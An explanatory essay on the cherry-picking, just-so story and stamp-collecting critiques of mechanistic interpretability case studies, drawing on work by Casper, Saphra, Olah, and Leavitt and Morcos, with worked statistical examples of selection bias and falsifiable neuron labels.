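# Cherry-picking, just-so story and stamp-collecting critiques of interpretability case studies

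## What interpretability case studies are, and three objections to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. Engineers design the training procedure, but the training itself sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the network's behaviour depends on, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Much of what researchers believe about the inside of these networks comes from case studies, which closely describe one neuron, feature, circuit or behaviour in one network or a few.

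Such studies are older than the term "mechanistic interpretability". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the modern ones to 2014, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus inspected the image classifier AlexNet and found edge detectors in its early layers and more complex patterns in the deeper ones. Within two years, other researchers had inspected individual neurons in text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classifier's decision.

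Critics make three complaints about interpretability case studies: that they show selected examples (cherry-picking), that they offer explanations nobody could refute (just-so stories), and that they collect true descriptions without arriving at a theory (stamp-collecting). People often conflate these complaints, which are easier to tell apart once you know how a case study proceeds.

### From one neuron to a circuit

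Suppose a researcher wants to know what one neuron in a language model does. A neuron, or unit, is an element of a network's layer that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result, called its activation, is a single number for each token (a word or piece of a word) the model reads.

The researcher runs a million passages through the model and sorts them by the neuron's activation. The top twenty, called its top-activating examples, all come from contracts and court judgments. She gives the neuron a short description, called a label, of "fires on legal text". With an image network, she could also have used feature visualization, which starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting image need not resemble any photograph in the dataset.

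Next she traces the neuron's connections. Its outgoing weights lead to a later neuron whose top examples are the names of parties to lawsuits, and its incoming weights come from neurons for "court" and "shall". So far she has only observed the neuron. To learn whether it affects what the model does, she has to intervene, and there are two standard ways to do that.

Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its activation with a neutral value such as its average over many texts, to see how the output changes. Suppose a model given "The court ordered the" assigns "defendant" a probability of 30% as the next word. If ablating a neuron lowers this to 22%, the neuron was contributing to the prediction. Activation patching means copying a component's activation from one input's run into another's. Suppose the same model assigns "defendant" 1% after "The chef ordered the". A researcher can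 run that sentence again with the neuron's activation copied from the court sentence, leaving the rest of the network to run as usual. If the probability rises to 9%, patching this one neuron has restored 8 of the 29 percentage points that separate the two sentences, a little over a quarter.

She then draws a diagram of the four neurons and their connections and calls it the model's legal-language circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that the researcher claims carries out a particular task. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as a sub-network that closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. Faithfulness is the usual word for how closely an explanation, or a circuit run alone, reproduces what the full network does.

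Researchers disagree about how complete such a diagram has to be. The best-known published example involves induction heads. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens in a transformer, the design behind current language models. Given the sequence ABABA, some heads search for an earlier A and others attend to the token that followed it, which helps the model predict B. Some researchers want an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads are only one component of that path. The account doesn't explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern or how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting another. Barez and colleagues also caution that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing that the mechanism has been precisely identified.

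### When the neuron is the wrong unit

Unlike the neuron for legal text, many real neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The early focus on single neurons came partly from the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual cell as the functional unit of the nervous system. But Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have found polysemantic neurons in both biological and artificial networks.

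For this reason, much recent work describes features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. If a layer has 1,000 neurons, its activations on one token form a list of 1,000 numbers, the vector *h*. A direction is another list of the same length, *v*, and the dot product *v·h* measures how far the activations point in that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which *v* has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

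A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that searches for such directions. It rewrites the activations as a sum:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here the *d*'s are directions from a large learned dictionary, each *f* is the strength of one feature on the current token, and *b* is a constant. Training favours accurate reconstruction and pushes most of the *f*'s to zero, so only a few features account for any one token. Researchers then treat each feature much as the researcher above treated her neuron. They collect top-activating examples, label the feature and perhaps ablate it. SAEs can yield millions of features, too many to inspect by hand, and Barez and colleagues describe a shift towards automation in which language models write many of the labels.

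Researchers can also combine features into an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that led to one output on one prompt, with estimated strengths of influence between them. They usually prune the weaker nodes and links to make the graph legible. Since each graph covers a single prompt, a claim about how the model behaves in general needs more evidence than one graph.

### Exploratory and confirmatory research

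Sharkey and colleagues divide this kind of work into three steps: decompose the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. This resembles an older distinction in statistics between exploratory and confirmatory research. In exploratory research, an investigator looks through data for patterns and forms a hypothesis. In confirmatory research, the investigator fixes the hypothesis first and then checks it against data that played no part in suggesting it. Both are legitimate, and Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, two researchers at Anthropic, have defended qualitative exploratory work. The problem is using the same data for both. For example, the twenty passages that suggested "fires on legal text" cannot also confirm it, because the researcher chose the label to fit them. She could instead test it with a held-out prediction, using the explanation to predict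 results on inputs or models that she did not use in forming it. Preregistration goes further by requiring her to publish the hypothesis, the test and the criterion of success before anyone has seen the data.

Researchers disagree about how far the field has got with testing. Barez and colleagues write that researchers often validate their methods by intuitive plausibility rather than by rigorous tests. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard for labels. They take understanding a network to mean being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

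### Cherry-picking

The cherry-picking objection is that readers see only the most favorable examples and so form too high an opinion of the whole set. In statistics the corresponding fault is selective reporting, where investigators publish the results they hoped for and leave out the rest. If someone runs twenty independent comparisons where no real effect exists, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If they reported only that comparison, it would look like a discovery.

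Selection can enter a case study through the choice of inputs and the choice of neuron. The top twenty passages out of a million are 0.002% of what the researcher ran. A neuron that fires at full strength on contracts may also fire at half strength on recipes and hymns, and the top twenty would not show this. As for the choice of neuron, suppose a neuron unrelated to any human concept has a 1 in 500 chance of having top examples that share a theme by coincidence. A layer of 3,000 such neurons would then contain about six that look meaningful, which is enough for a figure in a paper.

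Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has made this charge against interpretability work. It can apply even when everything in a study is true, because the error lies in how readers generalize from the examples to the rest of the network. Two pieces of information would help correct this error. One is coverage, the share of a network's units, inputs or performance that an explanation accounts for. The other is a null model, a comparison case in which the claimed structure should be absent, such as a network with random weights.

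### Just-so stories

The just-so story objection concerns how a researcher arrives at an explanation, and whether any result could count against it. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* (1902), children's tales about how animals got their peculiarities, such as the leopard's spots. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made it a term of criticism in a 1978 *New Scientist* article on sociobiology, the evolutionary study of social behaviour. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) set out the argument more fully. The relevant section is titled "Telling Stories". The essay never uses the phrase "just-so story" or mentions Kipling, although people often cite it for the phrase.

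They criticized a habit among evolutionary biologists of breaking an organism into separate traits and explaining each as designed by natural selection for a purpose. They objected that the only test an explanation had to pass was often consistency with natural selection, and that when one explanation failed, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind.

Gould and Lewontin's main example is David Barash's study of mountain bluebirds. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males attacked the dummy and, to a lesser degree, their own mates the first time, and were much less aggressive the later times. Barash explained that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might simply have come to recognize the dummy, which could easily be tested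 by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another team repeated the work on a related species and found no aggression towards mates. That team proposed that replacement females must be scarcer in its species, and concluded that both sets of results fitted evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin questioned the value of a theory "that cannot fail in careful study".

One half of the charge can hold without the other, as another anecdote in the same essay shows. The philosopher Herbert Spencer, after giving Francis Galton his fingerprints, reasoned from purpose alone that the ridges must protect the delicate mouths of the sweat glands between them. Galton replied that the ducts open along the crests of the ridges. Spencer had reached his story in a dubious way, but it made a definite claim about anatomy, which Galton could refute.

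Naomi Saphra, among others, has applied the charge to interpretability. In the case of the legal-text neuron, the charge would be that the researcher saw the examples first and then found words to fit them. If the neuron later fires on a sermon, she can widen the label to "formal language"; if it fires on a recipe, to "instructions". Revising a hypothesis after a failure is ordinary science, and Sharkey and colleagues recommend improving either the hypothesis or the way of dividing up the network. Gould and Lewontin accepted revision and allowed that the newer stories might all be right, but they wanted biologists to consider that a different kind of explanation might be needed. For instance, a trait might be a by-product of something else, as the tapering spaces beneath a dome are a by-product of setting it on arches.

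### Stamp-collecting

Nearly everyone credits Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, with the remark "All science is either physics or stamp collecting," but the evidence is thin. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2015) found no such remark in his books, articles or interviews. The earliest trace is in a 1939 book by the physicist J. D. Bernal, published two years after Rutherford's death, which mentions that Rutherford used to divide science into physics and stamp collecting but doesn't give his exact words. In 1952 a New Zealand journal printed the familiar sentence and attributed it to an unnamed person overheard after one of Rutherford's lectures. A 1962 book, *Rutherford at Manchester*, quotes it without a citation, according to the quotation site TodayInSci. Rutherford may well have said something like it, but the wording is known only secondhand.

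The stamp-collecting objection is that case studies, even when their descriptions are true, may not add up to anything general, such as a law that holds across networks or a principle that tells a researcher what to expect in the next one. The physicist Chad Orzel answered the stamp-collecting insult in *APS News* in 2014, arguing that other sciences reached their modern theories by first gathering a huge number of "stamps". The best illustration is Darwin, who studied organisms in obsessive detail before he published *On the Origin of Species*. Orzel still allowed that the insult has some truth in it. Critics and defenders can therefore agree that interpretability researchers are collecting, but disagree about whether their collection is leading to general theories.

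### One fault without the others

Suppose the researcher writes down in advance that her neuron will fire on at least 90% of 5,000 new legal passages and on fewer than 5% of other passages, and the prediction comes true. Her label is then not a just-so story. But she has still cherry-picked if she went through 400 neurons to find this one and presents it as typical of the layer.

A researcher might instead draw 200 neurons at random and publish all of them, with examples from the whole range of activations. Nobody could then accuse her of cherry-picking. But her labels would still be just-so stories if she stretched each one to cover whatever the neuron fired on and could name no result that would make her withdraw it.

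Even if she drew the neurons at random and tested every label on new text, she could still be accused of stamp-collecting. She would have 200 accurate descriptions of neurons in one layer of one network, but they might not help her predict what neuron 201 does, or what she would find if she trained the network again from a different starting point. A colleague who claims that every language model above a certain size contains a legal-text neuron has at least proposed something general, but he may have checked only three models out of thirty and reported the three that fit his claim.

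## The cherry-picking charge

Stephen Casper made the fullest version of the cherry-picking charge in a 2023 series of blog posts, written while he was a doctoral student at MIT. He also co-wrote *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which surveys more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks and calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive".

Casper complains that researchers use their best results as evidence of how well a method works in general, and rarely tell readers how many other neurons they tried. He thinks this matters because he wants interpretability tools to find faults in AI systems that people will rely on. Nobody chooses which faults a system has, so such a tool has to work in the average case, and preferably in the worst.

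### Casper's examples

Several of Casper's examples come from *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Chris Olah and colleagues about generating images that activate the units of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), an image classifier. The article's cover images are vivid and easy to describe. Casper invited readers to compare them with random entries in OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, and reproduced several from a deep layer of another classifier, Inception-v4. These were much harder to make sense of, and he said they were typical in his experience.

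The comparison is suggestive but not controlled. Inception-v4 is a different network from GoogLeNet, and the look of these images depends heavily on how they are made. As *Feature Visualization* explains, adjusting pixels without any constraint produces noise, so researchers add constraints, for instance by penalizing fine-grained patterns or requiring the image to keep activating the unit when it is shifted or rotated. A fairer test would compare the cover images with a random sample from GoogLeNet, made with the same settings. The article's appendix makes this possible because it shows an image for every channel (a unit applied at every position in the picture). But showing an image for every unit doesn't explain every unit, and the two are easy to confuse. In Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the blog post that announced the article, the team wrote that it could visualize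 what every neuron in the network detects.

Casper also criticized the article's treatment of one neuron, unit 55 in layer mixed4e, which it describes as responding to cats, foxes and cars. Casper thought the car hoods looked more like pool tables. He called it a great hypothesis that the neuron is polysemantic, but said the evidence didn't show that the list was complete or useful. He also asked why researchers needed generated images if they were going to check them against photographs from the dataset, and pointed out that photographs had helped people more in an experiment by Borowski and colleagues. The article's reason is that photographs can contain things that merely accompany whatever the neuron responds to, while optimization adds only what activates it. When a reader raised this, Casper agreed that generated images could usefully supplement photographs, though he still wanted stricter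 tests.

I think selection does little to weaken the main point of this example. The article used the neuron to argue that individual neurons may be the wrong units for understanding a network, and one clear case is enough to show that such neurons exist, though not how common they are. Casper's doubt about completeness has more support. Three years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The earlier list had included foxes but not cat legs.

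Casper's complaint about circuits also concerns *Zoom In*. In one of the article's examples, a neuron that detects rough curves feeds a neuron that detects cleaner curves at the same angle, and the positive weights between them lie along the shape of the curve. Casper accepted this as a great hypothesis too. But he objected that the article picked a few subnetworks from the enormous number possible in a large network and presented them as coherent circuits without correcting for the number of candidates.

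Two neighbouring layers of 500 neurons each have 250,000 pairs between them. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about 12,500 pairs will pass it by luck. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that a pair counts only if chance would produce so strong a result less than once in five million tests. Olah and colleagues recognized their patterns by eye, so before applying the correction, someone would have to define a measure, such as how closely the weights trace a curve, and work out how often chance alone produces a high score.

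Searching through subnetworks can also create one that performs a task, rather than find one the network already used for it. Casper cited work by Ramanujan and colleagues, who got networks to perform tasks just by deleting the parameters that didn't help. If a researcher keeps only the parts of a network that are good at a task, those parts may do it well in isolation even if the full network never used them that way.

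The claim in *Zoom In* most exposed to the charge is that the typical neuron, or in some cases a direction combining several neurons, is understandable. Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of studying neurons had persuaded them of this. It is a claim about how common understandable neurons are, but they supported it with their experience and chosen examples rather than a count from a random sample.

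Finally, Casper applied the charge to the choice of tasks. He wrote that the case studies he was criticizing gave no reason for their choice of tasks, none of which seemed especially important for AI safety, and that some results could therefore have been "effectively p-hacked", a term for selective reporting. This is a complaint about missing information, since he offered no evidence that anyone had tried and discarded other tasks.

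Casper's other point about tasks holds even if nobody hides failures. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that the field was getting better at testing hypotheses about mechanisms, but that coming up with them was about as hard as getting a computer to write programs or translate them between languages. Researchers had avoided much of this difficulty by choosing very simple problems whose algorithms a person can guess. But people use neural networks mainly for problems that nobody knows how to solve with a simple program, so success on the simple ones is weak evidence about the rest.

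### What a few clean examples can show

Suppose a network has 10,000 meaningless units, and 0.5% of them look clean because their top examples happen to share a theme. A researcher then has 50 clean-looking units to choose from. If her paper shows six of them, a reader can't tell this network from one in which 90% of units are clean, because a researcher who is free to choose could find six in either.

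If six units are drawn at random instead, the chance that all are clean is 0.9⁶, or 53%, in the second network and 0.005⁶, or about 1 in 64 trillion, in the first.

Even so, six is a small sample. If a share *p* of a network's units fail to look clean, the chance that six random draws all succeed is (1 − *p*)⁶. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

If 39% of a network's units fail, six units drawn at random will still all succeed about one time in twenty, so six successes out of six rule out only failure rates above 39% at 95% confidence. Thirty out of thirty lower that limit to about 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 successes without a failure. A study of this kind is still useful when it reports failures. A researcher who draws thirty units at random and finds six failures can say that the true failure rate is probably between 8% and 39%, which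 she couldn't estimate from any number of hand-picked successes.

The 0.5% in this example is an assumption, and the real rate of coincidence might be much higher. If it were 5%, there would be 500 clean units to choose from. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in the network's activations often seem interpretable, though less often than individual neurons do. The article shows some of these directions, which its caption describes as hand-picked for interpretability. But random directions are an imperfect guide to the rate of coincidence, because each one mixes neurons that training has already shaped.

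Selection matters much less when a researcher then tests the unit she selected. Suppose she picks a promising unit out of 10,000 and runs four new tests on it, each of which a meaningless unit would pass 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, a meaningless unit passes all four with probability 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, so even if she had tested all 10,000 units, she should expect only about 0.06 false successes. Passing all four tests makes her claim about this unit hard to dismiss as luck, though it isn't evidence about her other units.

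### Rewarding the best case

Casper worries more about how selection shapes the field over time. One method might explain 2% of neurons beautifully and get the rest wrong, while another gives a rough but correct account of 70%. In a paper that shows six examples, the first would look better. If reviewers and readers reward it, other researchers will build on it, and the field will get better at producing striking examples while its typical explanation stays poor. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it.

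Räuker and colleagues add that the bias favours simple mechanisms. Some of a network's computations are probably easier for people to understand than others, and a method that works only on the easy ones can look as good as a more general method if researchers show only easy cases. For instance, a method that can find any direction would look no better than one limited to single neurons if every published example involved one neuron. The survey recommends testing methods on neurons or subtasks chosen at random or by someone trying to make the method fail. It also recommends stating clearly when a method works only in limited cases.

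The gap between best and average performance is real for at least some methods. Räuker and colleagues cite a dozen works in which a method tended to do well on only a fraction of examples. The claim that this gap has steered research in a bad direction is harder to assess, because neither the survey nor Casper's posts measured that effect. The later shift from single neurons to features counts somewhat against the claim. Researchers moved to the more general kind of description partly because of awkward examples such as the cat-and-car neuron, which Olah and his co-authors published as a problem in both articles.

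### How common evaluation by anecdote is

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known figure for how often papers rely on anecdotes alone. It reviews papers published at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining machine learning models. Of those, 33% supported the method only with anecdotal evidence, typically a few individual examples that look reasonable. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the explanations on people. The share relying on anecdotes alone fell over the period.

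This figure doesn't measure cherry-picking directly, because an author can offer anecdotes without selecting them, for example by printing the first three images in the test set. The review also covers a much wider field than case studies of neurons and circuits, since most of the methods in it explained single predictions, often by scoring how much each part of the input mattered.

But the 58% may make the field look more rigorous than it was. Nauta and colleagues found that 73 papers measured exactly one property of their explanations, often coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with what people already believe. An explanation can agree with common sense and still misdescribe the model. The review quotes a warning from Leavitt and Morcos that unverified intuition can mislead, and a coherence score measures agreement with intuition without verifying that the intuition is correct.

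In *Position*, a position paper from the July 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that explainability researchers produce too many methods and give too little attention to what the methods are for. They repeat the one-in-three figure without recounting it, so it still describes papers from 2020 and earlier. Their own survey covers 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, about 19% of them on mechanistic interpretability. Of all the papers surveyed, 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve.

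The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the papers and record only what each one claimed. When they checked 25 of its answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be about 70%. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eight said they either hadn't checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, and fifteen said one of their difficulties was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

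Moshkovitz and colleagues say they aim their criticism mainly at methods that promise to be useful to someone, and much less at research on model internals done for scientific understanding. Many case studies would fall into the second group. Casper would probably not exempt the work he criticized, because its proponents often justify it by its value for AI safety, and he thinks anyone who makes that argument should accept an engineer's standard of evidence.

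He also searched the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, for titles containing the word "interpretability". He found four and judged that none evaluated its method in a way an engineer would find compelling. Choosing papers by a fixed rule was a sensible precaution against cherry-picking. But even if the four were a random sample, the arithmetic above shows that zero out of four would be compatible with up to 53% of such papers being well evaluated.

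### Concessions and replies

Casper concedes that it is fine for a paper to open with an attractive figure that helps readers build intuition, and admits to choosing the rosiest example for this purpose himself. He singles out two case studies as thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, one of curve detectors in InceptionV1 and one of a small network that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). He also says that all the works he criticizes make fairly compelling cases for their hypotheses. He wants exploratory research to continue, but as a smaller share of the field, and told Filan that he was trying to pull the balance towards the middle.

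These concessions narrow the charge considerably. If the individual findings are mostly sound, the remaining questions are how far they represent the rest of the network and whether the same methods would work on problems the researchers hadn't chosen.

Olah and Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study, both discussed the criticisms with Casper, and Nanda corrected a mistake about the induction heads study in a draft. Two years later Casper and Nanda, along with several researchers from Anthropic, co-wrote Sharkey and colleagues' survey of the field's open problems, so the two sides are hardly hostile to each other.

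The clearest replies are in the criticized articles, which appeared years before Casper's posts. Olah and colleagues called their three main claims speculative and their examples illustrative, warned that the essay might be giving "an overly rosy picture", and then immediately discussed polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020), in *Thread*, similarly asked readers to treat the series that *Zoom In* opened as early-stage exploratory research. These caveats answer well the charge that the researchers hid the weaknesses of their evidence, but a count of how many neurons are understandable is still missing.

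A later article in the series comes closer to doing so. It sorts all the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into groups, and readers worried about cherry-picking can click on any neuron's image to see its weights to the 50 neurons in the previous layer that it is most connected to. This leaves little room to choose which neurons to show. But neurons in early layers mostly detect simple features such as edges, colours and curves, and Olah and colleagues describe such detectors as less controversial than detectors for ears or faces. The images that Casper found hard to read came from a deep layer.

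## The just-so story charge and labels that cannot be refuted

A researcher who described every neuron in a network would answer the cherry-picking charge but could still explain each one wrongly. Naomi Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in the online magazine *The Gradient*, argues that researchers risk this error when they look only at a finished network.

Saphra opens with the example of the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, she writes, Europeans believed that a cuckoo's egg honoured the nesting bird by letting it show Christian hospitality, and that the bird fed its guest more eagerly than its own evicted chicks. Darwin's work on such birds cast doubt on this in 1859. Watching the nest more closely wouldn't have helped, because an observer would see a bird feeding a chick under either explanation. Recognizing that the nesting bird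 was being tricked took some knowledge of how the behaviour evolved.

Saphra uses "interpretability creationism" to mean analysing the final state of a model while ignoring how it changed during training. She grants that training isn't literally evolution, but she draws on biology for several reasons why a structure might exist without being useful. It may be a vestige that has lost its original function, like the human tailbone, or a side effect that never had a function, as she says of junk DNA. Vestiges are plausible in language models because the models change so much during training. At first they predict each word mostly from the few words before it, and they pick up grammar only later.

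Researchers can ablate a structure to test whether the network uses it. Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions, but thinks interventions can mislead. Changing one unit slightly may miss effects that depend on several units together. An intervention can also put the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically even if the altered part was unimportant.

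These problems make ablation weaker evidence, but it is still evidence. A surgeon who knew nothing about monkeys but saw no ill effects from removing tailbones would have good reason to think them useless, though she couldn't tell whether they had ever been useful. Saphra's argument is therefore stronger against claims about why a structure exists than against claims about what it does now. She also says that some simple claims need no training history, such as that a neuron activates in the presence of a certain property. This covers "fires on legal text" but not "the model uses this neuron to write contracts."

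### Saphra's text classifiers

Saphra nearly made this mistake herself. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, compared text classifiers trained the same way but with different random seeds. The researchers measured the loss (a measure of error) along a straight line between the weights of two models. The models formed clusters, with the loss staying low between models in the same cluster and rising to a high barrier between models in different clusters. In one task, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another. On unfamiliar kinds of text, the models in one cluster behaved as if word order didn't matter, while those in another relied on rules of thumb about syntax.

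The team suspected that each training run had settled into one of several valleys in the loss surface and stayed there. But one cluster might have been an earlier stage of the other. In that case, the models in it would eventually have moved on, and the team would have found only that some runs were slow.

To decide between these explanations, the team looked at checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights saved partway through training. Models near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to it during training, which supported the valley explanation. Some other models crossed to the better cluster, so the rival explanation was true of part of the data.

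Saphra proposes that anyone who analyses a finished model should repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints to see whether the explanation still makes sense. She says this takes little extra work because several families of language models come with public checkpoints. Three years later, Barez and colleagues wrote that most interpretability research still treats a trained model as static.

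### What earlier checkpoints revealed

Class-selective neurons are a good example of a vestige. Such a neuron responds much more to one class of image, say goldfish, than to others, so it is easy to label. But several studies had found that removing these neurons from a trained network did little harm. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked why networks learn them at all. They scored each unit in ResNet-50, an image classifier, with an index that is essentially

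*SI* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂)

where *μ*₁ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and *μ*₂ its average on the rest. A unit that averages 3 on goldfish and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only to goldfish scores 1.

In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and then fell over the next few passes. Ablating the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, though it always did less damage than ablating random units. The researchers also trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, which significantly reduced accuracy when applied from the start but barely changed it when applied only from the fifth pass on.

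In the last layers, however, selectivity stayed high and the selective units remained important throughout. The position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which Saphra co-wrote, cites selective neurons as a promising idea that training analysis explained away, but doesn't mention this exception. Ablations of finished networks had already cast doubt on the neurons' importance, and the training history mainly explained why they were there.

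Induction heads are a harder case because the original account already had evidence from training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that these pattern-copying heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. It reported that the heads formed at about the time this ability improved.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose activations carry a compact representation of the task. They gave 12 language models ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. Heads of one kind tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other, so ablating the top induction heads also removed some function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the leading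 function-vector heads hurt performance about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the induction heads still hurt performance seriously.

Much of the disagreement with the earlier study comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models.

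Training checkpoints show that many function-vector heads started out behaving like induction heads and lost that behaviour as they took on the new one, while no head went the other way. This helps to explain why the two kinds of head resemble each other. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction heads early in training could test this by showing whether function-vector heads still form.

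*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines how the behavior in another well-known case study develops during training. In that case study, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In finished models, some attention heads help by suppressing the repeated name. But early in training, models in the Pythia family preferred "John", so the preference for "Mary" did not simply grow as these heads developed. At its lowest point, a version with 160 million parameters chose correctly only 32% of the time, even though its general ability to predict text was improving.

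The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the second "John" with random numbers of the same overall size. They measured the effect by subtracting the model's score for the repeated name from its score for the correct one. At the low point, the disruption raised this difference from −0.75 to +0.17, so it helped. At the end of training, the same disruption lowered it from +3.79 to −0.34. At the low point, the head that most suppresses the repeated name in the finished model gave that name less than 1% of its attention. These results don't refute the account of the finished model, but inferring the model's history from that account would have given the wrong answer.

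### From a vague hypothesis to a testable one

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who both worked on the class-selectivity study, made a more general complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argued that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition, which is essential for raising questions but unreliable for answering them. For example, most people picture a bell curve as a hill with most of its mass near the centre. But in a thousand dimensions, nearly all the mass lies in a thin shell, like a soap bubble, about 32 standard deviations from the centre.

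Visualizations make the problem worse, because a striking image can make people feel they understand a network whether or not it depicts the network accurately. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Ferenc Huszár in which a neuron responds to images of random static, but the image that optimization produces for it may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. They also complain that researchers too rarely quantify their claims. Someone who judges images by eye may read their own ideas into them, as people do with the inkblots in a Rorschach test.

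To show how to do better, they start with a poor hypothesis about feature-selective neurons (neurons that respond to a particular property of the input) and improve it in three steps:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function," where DNN stands for deep neural network. Nothing could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague.
2. If feature selectivity is important, networks should contain feature-selective neurons. This adds a prediction that could fail. But some neurons may look selective by chance, and others may be selective without being useful, so finding a few proves little.
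3. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, ablating feature-selective neurons should lower accuracy. This adds a causal claim and an experiment to test it.
4. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary, ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and the more selective the neurons, the bigger the drop. If the network relies more on patterns across neurons, removing a curve direction that combines several neurons should do more damage than ablating single ones. This adds a rival hypothesis, and predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be.

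The fourth step does the most to guard against just-so stories. Ablating almost any useful neuron might lower accuracy a little, so a drop that occurs mainly on round objects and in proportion to selectivity fits far fewer explanations than a drop alone.

But ablation can't settle the third and fourth hypotheses. As Leavitt and Morcos point out earlier in the same paper, ablating a neuron shows only what happens to a network that developed with that neuron in place, not whether the network needed to learn such neurons at all. The penalty on selectivity during training is a better test of that.

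### How a label can absorb any result

If a neuron labeled "fires on legal text" also fires on a recipe, a researcher can save the label in several ways. She can widen it to "instructions", call the neuron polysemantic and say that it detects both legal text and recipes, or, if the activation was weak, say that only strong activations count. Any of these might be correct, since many neurons are polysemantic and weak activations may be noise. But if she chooses among them only after seeing the result, no result can count against her explanation.

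Widening a label can make it wrong about many more passages. Suppose the neuron fires on 2% of all passages, and 40% of all passages are formal writing. Even if every passage it fires on is formal, it fires on only 5% of formal writing, so the label "fires on formal writing" is wrong about the other 95%. The researcher won't discover this from top-activating examples, because they never include passages on which the neuron is silent.

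A researcher who calls a neuron polysemantic can add to its label only the exact things it fired on. The resulting list may fit everything seen so far, but "legal text and recipes" gives no reason to expect the neuron to fire on hymns, and if it does, she can add hymns too. She can reasonably dismiss weak activations if she sets the threshold in advance and admits that she hasn't explained what falls below it.

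To make a neuron's label refutable, a researcher needs a fixed threshold for counting the neuron as firing, say 20% of its maximum activation, and a rival label. "Legal text" and "formal language" both predict that the neuron will fire on a contract. They make opposite predictions about a physics paper, which is formal but not legal, and about a chatty text message on a custody hearing, which is legal but not formal. If the neuron fires on physics papers but not on such messages, the researcher has to give up "legal text".

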